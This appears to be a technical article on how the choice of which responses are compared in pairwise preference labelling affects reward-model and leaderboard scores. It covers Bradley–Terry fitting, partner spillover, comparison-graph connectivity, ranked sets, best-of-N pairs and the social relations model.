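# Comparison-graph designs for averaging out partner effects in preference data collection

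## How the partner enters a pairwise preference label

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses a judge (a person or a language model) prefers. The responses are usually two answers to the same prompt, though researchers also compare essays, words, translations and whole AI systems this way. Chatbot developers collect these labels in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they use the labels to train a "reward model" that can score any answer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Public leaderboards also use pairwise preference labels to rank chatbots.

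Reward models and leaderboards both need a per-response score, a single number meant to hold no matter which other response the response is compared with. Pairwise labels don't give this score directly, because each label judges a response against another response, its partner, and the partner can change the result. A comparison design is the rule that decides which responses are compared. A round robin compares every response with every other, while a fixed-baseline design compares every response with the same partner. Other designs choose partners at random or based on the results so far. How well a design separates a response's own score from the influence of its partners depends on how a partner can affect a label.

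### From labels to scores

The judge reads a prompt and two answers and marks a preference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual scales, which have either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before they train a reward model on it. Lambert also warns that the winner, which practitioners call the "chosen" answer, is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

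The standard way to turn wins into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s and sets

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).

The log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal s(A) − s(B).

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 labels, and B beats a third response, C, in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.099 and 0.405. If C's score is set to 0, B's score is 0.405 and A's is 1.504. The model also predicts the result for A against C, a pair that nobody labelled. The odds multiply to 4.5 to 1, so A should win 82% of the time. The zero point is arbitrary because predictions depend only on the differences between scores, which stay the same if ten is added to all three.

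With more labels than this, analysts fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, and training adjusts the network until chosen answers outscore rejected ones by as much as the labels support.

### Strength, spillover and the pair-specific effect

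Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and one response soundly advises blotting the stain, then using cold water and a little dish soap. This response wins almost every label when paired with a rambling answer that recommends bleach, but mostly loses when paired with an answer that gives the same advice and adds what to do with wool. A strong partner lowers a response's win rate without changing its quality. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for partner strength by including the partner's score in its formula. In the numerical example, B won 25% of its labels against A and 60% against C, and both results lead to the same score for B once the scores of A and C are known.

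Any answer looks crisp beside a 900-word unbroken block of text. If A is paired with one, a judge who rates both answers from 1 to 7 might give A a 6, where A alone would have earned a 5. Another short answer in A's place would have received the same increase. This is partner spillover, a shift that a given partner causes in the judged value of any response beside it.

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for spillover, and a line of algebra shows where it goes. Write e(B) for the shift that B causes in its neighbour. The log-odds that A beats B become

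[s(A) + e(B)] − [s(B) + e(A)] = [s(A) − e(A)] − [s(B) − e(B)].

The right-hand side is again a difference of two per-response numbers. So if each response shifts every response it is paired with by the same amount, the model still fits perfectly, but the "score" it returns is the response's own value minus the shift it gives to others. Win-or-lose labels cannot separate these two quantities, however many pairs one collects. Separating them requires richer data, such as a separate rating of each response in the pair. The combined score is the right number for predicting the next side-by-side comparison, but the wrong one for measuring how good an answer is to a user who sees only that answer.

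Some evidence suggests that judging answers side by side changes the verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators saw both answers of a pair together and rated each from 1 to 7. The resulting order was inconsistent with ratings of single answers on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities in the two settings. Some of the 58% is probably noise rather than spillover, since two rounds of the same rating task would not agree perfectly either. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges by planting distractor features, which are superficial traits that the judge favours. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

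The last partner effect, the pair-specific effect, is the part of a pair's result that the two per-response scores do not explain. Imagine a near-copy of A that differs in one word, recommending hot water, which sets the stain. Next to A, the mistake is the only difference, and A wins easily. Next to a very different answer, built around salt and white vinegar, the judge may miss the mistake. The near-copy then does nearly as well against that answer as A does, yet it loses heavily to A. Bower and Balzano, in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), model this effect as a matter of attention. If a few features stand out in a pair, the judge compares only those, and they vary from pair to pair. The Bradley–Terry model assumes there is no such effect, so it would predict a near-even result between A and the near-copy.

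Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured partner effects in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across all the votes, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, relative to unrelated pairs. That factor turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. It was 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

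These effects are moderate, and correcting for family ties left the order of models almost unchanged, mainly because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The effects also describe whole models, averaged over many prompts, and it is less clear whether two single answers to one prompt behave the same way. In a set of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a factor of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data on its own. This unresolved case matters most for training, because reward-model data often pair two answers from one model.

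### The no-interference assumption

A per-response score means what people want it to mean only if the value a judge puts on a response does not depend on which response is shown beside it. This is the no-interference assumption. It rules out spillover and the pair-specific effect but allows for partner strength, since a strong partner wins because of its own value.

The term "interference" comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of interventions. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, gives the usual examples. One person's vaccination can affect a neighbour's outcome, and pesticide from one field can reach the next, so comparing fields no longer isolates the effect of each field's own treatment. Schomaker regards no interference as largely the same requirement as "consistency", the condition that the outcome observed under a treatment is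 the one belonging to that treatment.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, carried this apparatus over to reward models. They list three assumptions that give the labels a causal reading:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one that this judge would give to this prompt and this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and pairs a judge sees is unrelated to what the judge would prefer. It fails, for instance, when medical experts write their own specialist prompts and also like jargon.
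- Positivity: every prompt and pair has some chance of coming up.

The list doesn't include an assumption of no interference between partners, and none is needed at this stage. They define the "treatment" as the prompt together with both answers, so any effect the partner has on the judge is already part of the outcome. The three assumptions are enough to identify how often judges would prefer A to B.

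The assumption enters one step later, unnamed, when Kobalczyk and van der Schaar move from pairs to single answers. They write the chance of a win as a function of R(x, y) − R′(x, y′), where x is the prompt and y and y′ are the answers, so the reward of y does not depend on its partner y′. Their result that the labels identify differences in reward depends on this equation. In a footnote, they allow the left-hand answer to get systematically higher rewards than the right-hand one, so an answer's reward may depend on its position on the screen but not on its partner's content. A lab could therefore randomise its labelling perfectly, satisfy all three listed assumptions, and still hold labels that no single score per answer can reproduce.

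According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), such scores exist if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every labelled pair equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers. Human judgements may not meet this condition, and when they don't, the fitted scores are only the closest approximation the formula allows.

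### The comparison graph

Whether anyone would notice a failure depends on which pairs the judges saw. A comparison graph shows the design as a point for each response and a line for each labelled pair. It is connected if a path of lines joins every response to every other.

Scores share a common scale only if the comparison graph is connected. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding any constant to the scores of A and B alone leaves every prediction for a labelled pair unchanged, so the labels can't determine whether A is better than C. Connectedness is only the minimum requirement. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of labels needed for a good estimate depends on both how well the comparisons connect the responses and how far the win probabilities are from even.

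A connected graph does not always test the score model. In the earlier example with A, B and C, if only A–B and B–C have labels, some set of scores fits both win rates exactly, as long as neither is 0% or 100%. With C fixed at 0, the B–C win rate determines B's score, and the A–B win rate then determines A's. A perfect fit here is no evidence for the model, because any two such win rates can be fitted perfectly.

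The scores from the other two pairs predict that A beats C 82% of the time. If labels on A–C show A winning only 70%, the log-odds are 0.847 instead of the 1.504 that the other two pairs imply, and no three scores fit all three results. Chance can also produce such a gap. With 100 labels on each pair, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real discrepancy. With 1,000 on each, it would be about 5.5.

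The contradiction can arise without a circular triad, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In this case, that means A must beat C at least 75% of the time, the higher of the win rates for A over B and B over C. A win rate of 70% violates this requirement even though A still beats C more often than not. A win rate of 78% would satisfy it but still differ from the rate the scores predict.

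The number of such checks is the number of independent cycles, which in a connected graph equals the number of labelled pairs minus the number of responses plus one. Three responses with two labelled pairs have 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 independent cycles, and labelling the third pair adds one. With ten responses, a fixed-baseline design has nine pairs and no cycles, a ring has ten pairs and one cycle, and a round robin has 45 pairs and 36 independent cycles.

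Bakshi and colleagues ran this kind of check on a large scale. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the models' results against those opponents. If one score per model were enough, the direct log-odds would rise by 1 for each rise of 1 in the indirect log-odds. They rose by 0.99 for unrelated models and by 1.28 for two versions of the same model.

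Cycles expose only pair-specific effects. A spillover that is the same for every neighbour becomes part of the scores, as the algebra above shows, so it cancels around any cycle. Even a full round robin of win-or-lose labels will not reveal it. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that pairwise comparisons also cannot identify how the values of different options vary together, while choices of the best of three can.

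### The average win rate

Another option is to average win rates without fitting a model. A response's average win rate, also called its Borda score, is the chance that it beats a partner drawn uniformly at random from the pool. If A, B and C follow the Bradley–Terry scores above, A's average win rate is 78.4%, the mean of 75% and 81.8%. B's is 42.5% and C's is 29.1%.

A response's average win rate exists even when no set of scores fits the labels, as when they contain circular triads (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). When the Bradley–Terry model holds, average win rates rank the responses in the same order as the scores. Averaging also dilutes any pair-specific effects. With twenty partners, each of these effects has one twentieth of the weight it would have with a single partner. More partners can also make the estimate more precise.

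A drawback of the average win rate is that it depends on the pool. Removing C lowers B's average win rate from 42.5% to 25%, though B and the judges are unchanged. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the same property in leaderboards that rank models by their mean win rate across datasets. If a rival trains specifically for one dataset and overtakes a model there, the overtaken model's win rate falls even though its own result on the dataset stays the same. A response's raw share of wins also estimates its average win rate only if its partners were drawn evenly from the pool. A response that happened to meet weak partners will look better than it is.

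A fixed-baseline design uses only one partner, so the choice of that partner matters a great deal. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested different fixed partners with language models as judges. The correlation of the results with human judgements differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and the worst partner, depending on the judge. This effect was comparable to that of changing the judge, and often larger.

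## Reward-model training data: ranked sets and best-of-N pairs

A fixed-baseline design at least gives every response the same partner. The most common layout for reward-model training data has one labelled pair per prompt. A chatbot writes two answers, a judge marks the better one, and the process repeats with a new prompt. Each response is therefore compared with only one other, and that partner differs from pair to pair.

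With 10,000 prompts and one labelled pair per prompt, the comparison graph has 20,000 responses joined in 10,000 separate pairs. The number of independent cycles is the number of labelled pairs minus responses plus disconnected pieces, or 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0. No other comparison within a prompt helps separate a response's quality from its partner's. If the blotting advice for the wine stain beats the answer that recommends bleach, the winner may be very good or the loser very bad, and the label fits both equally well. If each response had its own free score, maximum likelihood would not give a finite gap between the two scores, because the winner has a 100% win rate and the fit keeps improving as the gap widens.

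A reward model avoids this problem because one network computes every score from the text instead of fitting each score separately, so labels on one prompt affect the scores on all the others. Suppose a toy reward model awards w points for a safety warning and v points for each extra hundred words. On the stain prompt, the winner has a warning that the loser lacks and is a hundred words longer, so the label gives evidence only about w + v. On a prompt about descaling a kettle, the winner again has the only warning but is a hundred words shorter, so the label gives evidence about w − v. Together, the two labels suggest that warnings count for more than length, which neither could show alone. The blotting answer's score therefore depends mostly on labels for other answers to other prompts, and its accuracy depends on judges valuing the same features on every prompt.

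*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measurement. The reward's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so the labels can't be used to tell whether an answer that scores 2.1 on the stain prompt is better than one that scores 1.7 on the kettle prompt.

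According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model suits chatbot arenas but falls short in reward modelling, where comparisons are extremely sparse and the model must also score unlabelled answers. The paper argues for cross-prompt labels, in which a judge compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Each label would join two pieces of the comparison graph, though the judge would have to answer a stranger question.

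If the network scores partners well, it adjusts for their strength. Spillover ends up in the score, as it does with any win-or-lose labels. A pair-specific effect cannot be detected within a prompt. Across prompts, it makes the network worse at predicting new labels, but so do noisy judges and a network too simple for the task, so a developer cannot identify the cause from the error rate.

### InstructGPT's ranked sets

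When a judge ranks several responses at once, each response is compared with more partners. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to rate each response from 1 to 7 and then rank all four to nine responses to the prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings for 33,207 prompts, which yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

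A set of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Only K − 1 score differences need to be estimated, because the zero point is arbitrary. The number of pairs beyond K − 1 equals the number of independent cycles.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Score differences | Independent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |

A single ranking, even of nine responses, leaves no room for testing the score model, because the pairwise results read off it can never form a cycle. Their consistency is therefore not evidence for the model. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A is recorded above C, even if the labeller would have preferred C when shown only A and C. Labelling each pair of four responses separately could produce 64 patterns, of which only 24 match a ranking. For nine responses, there are about 69 billion possible patterns and 362,880 rankings.

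Judges who see the pairs separately can notice that the near-copy wrongly recommends hot water when it is beside the original, and miss the mistake when it is beside the vinegar answer. A ranking gives the near-copy only one position, and a labeller who has just seen it beside the original will probably remember the mistake when comparing it with the vinegar answer. The data then don't show the pair-specific effect, though it would still occur for a judge who saw the pairs separately.

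If several labellers ranked the same set, the pairwise win rates might well form a cycle. Suppose three labellers give the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each labeller is consistent, so the cycle reflects disagreement between labellers and need not involve any pair-specific effect.

Ranking does not remove spillover either. Suppose each response shifts every other response on the screen by its own fixed amount, e. Each response then gains the total of all the shifts minus its own, so the order depends on s − e, just as it does with pairs. The 1-to-7 ratings might have helped separate s from e, but only if labellers gave each rating before seeing the other answers.

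The pairs in a set also share their errors. A labeller who misses a mistake in the worst of nine answers and ranks it first gets eight pairs wrong. Two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. A ranking of nine therefore carries less information than 36 separate labels, though it is much quicker to collect.

This overlap made the reward model overfit when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. In a single pass, the model learned quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new data. Each response in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass used it for up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one item in a training batch. The network then scores each of the nine responses once instead of processing 36 pairs, and its accuracy on held-out data was much better. They also divided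 each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four.

Sets for different prompts are not connected in the comparison graph, just as single pairs are not. Each prompt has only one set, whereas in a balanced block design each item appears in several small sets alongside different items.

### The closest fit depends on the mix of pairs

When no scores fit the judges' preferences, training returns the closest approximation, and Pukdee and colleagues worked out what "closest" means. They proved that, up to constants, the training loss equals

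Σ w · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The sum runs over all pairs. For a pair A and B, p is the rate at which judges prefer A, q is the rate that the scores predict, and w is the pair's share of the labels. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. Training minimises this sum, so pairs with more labels affect the result more.

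In the earlier three-response example, with win rates of 75% for A over B, 60% for B over C and only 70% for A over C, the closest fit depends on how many labels A–C has:

| Labels on A–C, relative to A–B and to B–C | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 74.0% | 59.0% | 80.3% |
| Equal | 70.4% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
| Ten times as many | 68.1% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

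The judges' preferences are the same in every row, yet A's lead over C shrinks from 1.41 to 0.88 on the score scale. The mix of pairs can also change the ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same score when every pair has the same number of labels. If A–B has ten times as many labels as each of the other pairs, the order is A, C, B. If B–C has the extra labels instead, the order is B, A, C.

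Analysts can sometimes correct an uneven mix of pairs by reweighting the labelled pairs. When each prompt has only one pair, no individual pair has enough labels for this, and the mix of kinds of pair matters instead, such as long answers against short ones.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 possible responses to each prompt. They started with preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For each prompt, they then took up to 20 triples of responses and made A win more often against B, B against C, and C against A. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same, although no scores could now fit the preferences exactly.

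Increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 reduced the error in the learned scores from about 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from about 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. More labels could not remove the pair-specific part of the win-rate error.

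The scores did not change because the shifts in win rates cancelled for each response under that dataset's mix of pairs. With a different mix, the same shifts would generally have changed the scores.

### Measuring connectivity

How fast training approaches the best-fitting scores depends on which pairs have labels. Pukdee and colleagues capture this with a measure of connectivity. Take two reward models, f and g, that the network could represent. Work out how much they differ in the score gaps they give to the labelled pairs, then divide by how much they differ across the responses that matter in the test:

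connectivity = minimum over f and g of { average of (Δf − Δg)² ÷ variance of (f − g) }.

Here Δf is the gap between the two scores that f gives to a pair. The average runs over labelled pairs, and the variance over test responses to the same prompt. The minimum occurs at the two models that are hardest to tell apart using the labels. When connectivity is close to zero, two models can agree on almost every labelled pair and still disagree badly on the test responses.

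If each response to a prompt has its own unconstrained score, connectivity depends only on the comparison graph. It equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from each pair's share of the labels. With ten responses and labels spread evenly over the compared pairs, connectivity is 2.22 for a round robin, 1.11 for a fixed-baseline design and 0.38 for a ring. It is zero for any disconnected graph. The ring contains a cycle, which allows a consistency check that the fixed-baseline design does not. However, the fixed-baseline design has nearly three times the ring's connectivity, because no response is more than two comparisons from any other.

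A network can link comparisons through features of the text. In the toy model with warnings and length, two labelled pairs on unrelated prompts can be enough to link them. If chosen and rejected answers always had the same length, the labels would not determine v, and connectivity would be zero. A more flexible network has equal or lower connectivity on the same data, because the minimum is taken over more candidate models. One pair per prompt therefore works to the extent that the network is restricted in the right way.

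The measure enters a guarantee on accuracy, defined as the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the right order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true score gap of at least k) − C/(k² × connectivity),

where C falls as the number of labels grows. Wide gaps tolerate larger errors, and high connectivity keeps the errors small. Another synthetic test varied the rejected responses from mostly weak to mostly strong, with the chosen responses shifting to keep the true scores fixed. Connectivity peaked at 3.97 for a nearly even draw and fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the extremes. Low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

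Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Each reward model was a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. The test set came from UltraFeedback and was relabelled by a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
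|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP performs better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller score gaps, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback, which has both wide gaps and fairly high connectivity, performs best. However, this is weak evidence, because there are only four datasets and they also differ in subject and label source. PKU-SafeRLHF also does no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

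The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Training pairs with the same distribution as the test pairs have a connectivity of 1 by definition, but UltraFeedback's is about 0.0009. The measure depends only on the worst of the thousands of directions in which the text features can vary, so small differences between samples may well lower it a lot. The datasets also differ in their prompts as well as their pairs, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a developer kept the same prompts and gave each response more partners.

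### Best-of-N pairs

Many developers select each preference pair from a larger set of answers instead of sampling only two. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either a random one of the others (best-versus-random) or the worst of them (best-versus-worst). With N = 2, both methods give an ordinary pair. Each prompt contributes one pair however large N is, so the other N − 2 answers are not used.

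Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They assume a judge who follows a fixed true reward, with no ties or errors. The chosen response is the best in the set that both responses come from, so the better of two given responses wins whenever they are paired, and every win rate is 0% or 100%. The Bradley–Terry model reaches 100% only with an infinite score gap, so no finite scores fit these rates. Training keeps widening the gaps until something stops it, such as a cap on the scores or the end of the run. The scores may rank the responses correctly, but the size of a gap no longer measures how strongly judges prefer one response over another.

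The Bradley–Terry form still holds if the rejected response is an independent draw from the chatbot. That draw is sometimes better than the best of N, so the worse response is labeled the winner. These false labels keep the win rates between 0% and 100%. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues proved that drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected.

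When the chatbot has many possible answers, each rare, this score is approximately (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of the chatbot's answers that the response beats. With an error-free judge, F is the average win rate, so the reward model learns the logarithm of the average win rate, scaled by N − 1. The score gap between an answer that beats 90% of the chatbot's answers and one that beats 50% is 0.59 with N = 2, which implies odds of 1.8 to 1. With N = 16, the gap is 8.8 and the odds are about 6,700 to 1. As N grows, the scores from best-versus-random pairs approach those from independent draws, provided the scores have a cap.

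The failure of the Bradley–Terry form depends on the judge making no errors. A reward model meets this assumption because it gives each response a fixed score. A human judge might pick each response in a set with probability proportional to e^s, where s is the response's score. Then, in any set containing A and B, the odds of picking A rather than B are e^s(A) to e^s(B), and the random choice of partner does not change them. Best-versus-random pairs would therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model with the original scores, but best-versus-worst pairs generally would not, because choosing the worst response widens the gap by an amount that depends on the rest of the set.

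A larger N also narrows the range of pairs. Suppose a chatbot has five equally likely answers. With N = 2, each of the ten possible pairs makes up 10% of the data. In best-versus-worst data, the share pairing the best answer with the worst rises to 31% with N = 4 and 94% with N = 16. As N grows, the comparison graph approaches a single edge between these two answers, and the three middle answers hardly appear. In best-versus-random data, the graph approaches a star with the best answer at the centre. This is effectively a fixed-baseline design with the strongest possible partner.

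Choosing N therefore involves a trade-off. Pukdee and colleagues show that score gaps grow roughly in proportion to N, which makes the order of two responses easier to learn from few labels. But connectivity falls as N grows, which makes it harder to learn about responses in the middle of the range. Pukdee and colleagues describe this fall as exponential in N, but their upper bound for independent partners contains a term that does not shrink as N grows. A star is still connected, and in the ten-response example above it has half the connectivity of a round robin. The single line is much worse because it leaves every response except the best and the worst unconnected.

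In a synthetic experiment with independent partners, a larger N gave higher accuracy when labels were scarce. From 8,192 labelled pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. A more realistic experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, answers from Llama 3.1 8B and an existing reward model as the judge. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and the advantage faded as their number grew, but N = 2 never did better than larger values. The paper suggests that connectivity may matter less there because the UltraFeedback test does not weigh all comparisons equally. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and about as well in large ones.

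The gap between two responses' scores grows with the share of the chatbot's answers that fall between them, so changing the rest of the pool changes the gap. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs and N = 4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring answers to the pool improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring answers reduced it substantially. This agrees with their prediction that safety training needs many mediocre answers between the harmful and the acceptable ones. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing answers from the middle of the range helped. This result supports their explanation less clearly, because it depends on the chatbot's middling answers already being about as good as the correct answers in the test.

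In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller dataset used a quarter of the pairs but required twice as many generated answers. It would also need less labeling if each pair took one label, but picking the best of 16 takes more work than picking the better of two. The paper says this takes no more than log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16. However, four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs 15 comparisons in total. A judge comparing two answers at a time would therefore make 30,720 comparisons for the smaller dataset and 8,192 for the larger one. The 15 results from each knockout would connect all 16 answers in one graph, but best-of-N training data keep only one pair per set.

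## Round-robin groups in social psychology: separating a person's score from a partner's influence

In best-of-N data, most responses have a single partner. Social psychologists often use the opposite design, a round robin, in which everyone in a small group rates everyone else. If Anna rates how much she likes Ben, her rating depends on how likeable Ben is, how generous Anna is with her ratings, and how well the two get on. The social relations model separates these three influences. The same algebra applies to preference labels, and we can use it to work out which partner effects a better choice of pairs can remove.

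### The social relations model

Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write person i's rating of person j as

y_ij = β + p_i + t_j + r_ij.

Here β is the grand mean of the ratings. The perceiver effect p_i is i's tendency to rate others high or low, and the target effect t_j is others' tendency to rate j high or low. The relationship effect r_ij is the remainder, i's particular view of j. Suppose the grand mean is 4, Anna's perceiver effect is +1, Ben's target effect is −0.5, and Anna's relationship effect toward Ben is +1.5. She then gives him 4 + 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 6, though most people would rate him lower.

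Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, credit Lev and Kinder (1957) with the first formal model of dyadic data. Warner, Kenny and Stoto (1979) then introduced a model that treats the effects as random draws from a population of people. Kenny dates the social relations model to his work with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, and says they named it after a Harvard department that no longer exists.

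Since nobody in these studies rates themselves, the table of ratings has an empty diagonal. Warner (1980), in *Round robin analysis of variance*, explains that the empty cells call for a modified analysis of variance. The reason is easiest to see in a worked example. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, gives a table of ratings for six people, in which person A's ratings of the others average 5.4 and the grand mean is 4.1. A therefore looks 1.3 points more generous than average. But A receives lower ratings than most, and A is the one person whom A doesn't rate. The people A does rate are slightly above the group's average as targets, which accounts for 0.09 of the 1.3 points and leaves a perceiver effect of 1.21. For a group of n people, the general formula is

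p_i = [(n − 1)² / n(n − 2)] × (mean rating i gives) + [(n − 1) / n(n − 2)] × (mean rating i receives) − [(n − 1) / (n − 2)] × (grand mean).

Swapping "gives" and "receives" turns this into the formula for the target effect.

These estimates still contain some of the relationship effects, because each is an average over only five partners. The variance of the six estimated perceiver effects is 1.772. When Kenny recalculated it for groups of five and four drawn from the same six people, it rose to 1.894 and 2.112. Relationship effects are expected to contribute 0.466 of the variance for six people. Subtracting that leaves 1.306, and the corresponding corrections for the smaller groups give the same figure. So even with five partners each, about a quarter of the apparent variation between perceivers came from particular pairings or from measurement error, which can't be separated using a single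 set of ratings.

A few missing ratings introduce little bias. In *TripleR*, a paper on software for the model, Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle deleted ratings at random from complete tables and compared the new estimates with the original ones. They consider the results relatively unbiased with up to one missing rating in a group of four, or four in a group of six. Groups of more than ten can lose 20% or more of their ratings. The software fills each gap with the average of the row and column means, so it underestimates the relationship variance as more ratings go missing.

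*Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory* applied the model to ratings from a series of laboratory sessions, providing evidence on how large relationship effects are in practice.

*Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory* reports that 49% of the variance in liking was relationship variance. For people's guesses about how much others liked them, 52% was perceiver variance. Target variance was 27% for both attractiveness and assertiveness, which are easier to observe. Kenny (2021) puts the relationship share at 57% for liking and 42% for trait ratings. One person's opinion is therefore a poor guide to how a group sees someone, even for visible traits. These figures describe people rating people, and the shares for chatbot answers could be very different.

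### What a forced choice cannot separate

In preference labelling, an outside judge does the rating. A partner can still shift a response's rating much as a generous perceiver shifts a target's. Write the judged value of response i beside response j as

v_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij.

Here m is the overall mean, a_i is response i's own value (the target effect) and b_j is the spillover from its partner j (the perceiver effect). The last term, g_ij, is the part of i's value specific to being beside j (the relationship effect).

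A forced choice, in which the judge only picks a winner, depends on the difference between the two values:

v_ij − v_ji = (a_i − b_i) − (a_j − b_j) + (g_ij − g_ji).

The spillover algebra is the same as before, apart from the pair term. Each response's own value appears only with its spillover subtracted, so no choice of pairs, not even a full round robin, can separate the two. Finer labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" don't help if they also depend only on the difference.

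Nestler and colleagues' table of ratings for a group of four people can also represent ratings of four responses. Each target becomes a response, and each perceiver becomes the partner it is paired with. The formulas above give the last three columns.

| Response | Beside 1 | Beside 2 | Beside 3 | Beside 4 | Own value a | Spillover b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
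| 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Response 1 has a slightly higher own value than response 4. But response 1 raises the ratings of its partners, while response 4 lowers them, so forced choices put response 1 last. Someone with only the forced choices could not tell that spillover caused this, because the same choices would result if response 1 were the worst of the four and no response had any spillover.

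Forced choices also hide part of the pair-specific effects, because they depend only on the difference g_ij − g_ji. If two responses make each other look better by the same amount, the effects cancel. Something similar happens with liking. Schönbrodt and colleagues cite correlations between two people's relationship effects of 0.26 for short acquaintances and up to 0.61 for long ones. The opposite happens with the stain-removal answer and its near-copy. Putting them side by side exposes the hot-water mistake, helping one answer and hurting the other, so the effect shows up in full. It isn't obvious which case is more common among chatbot answers.

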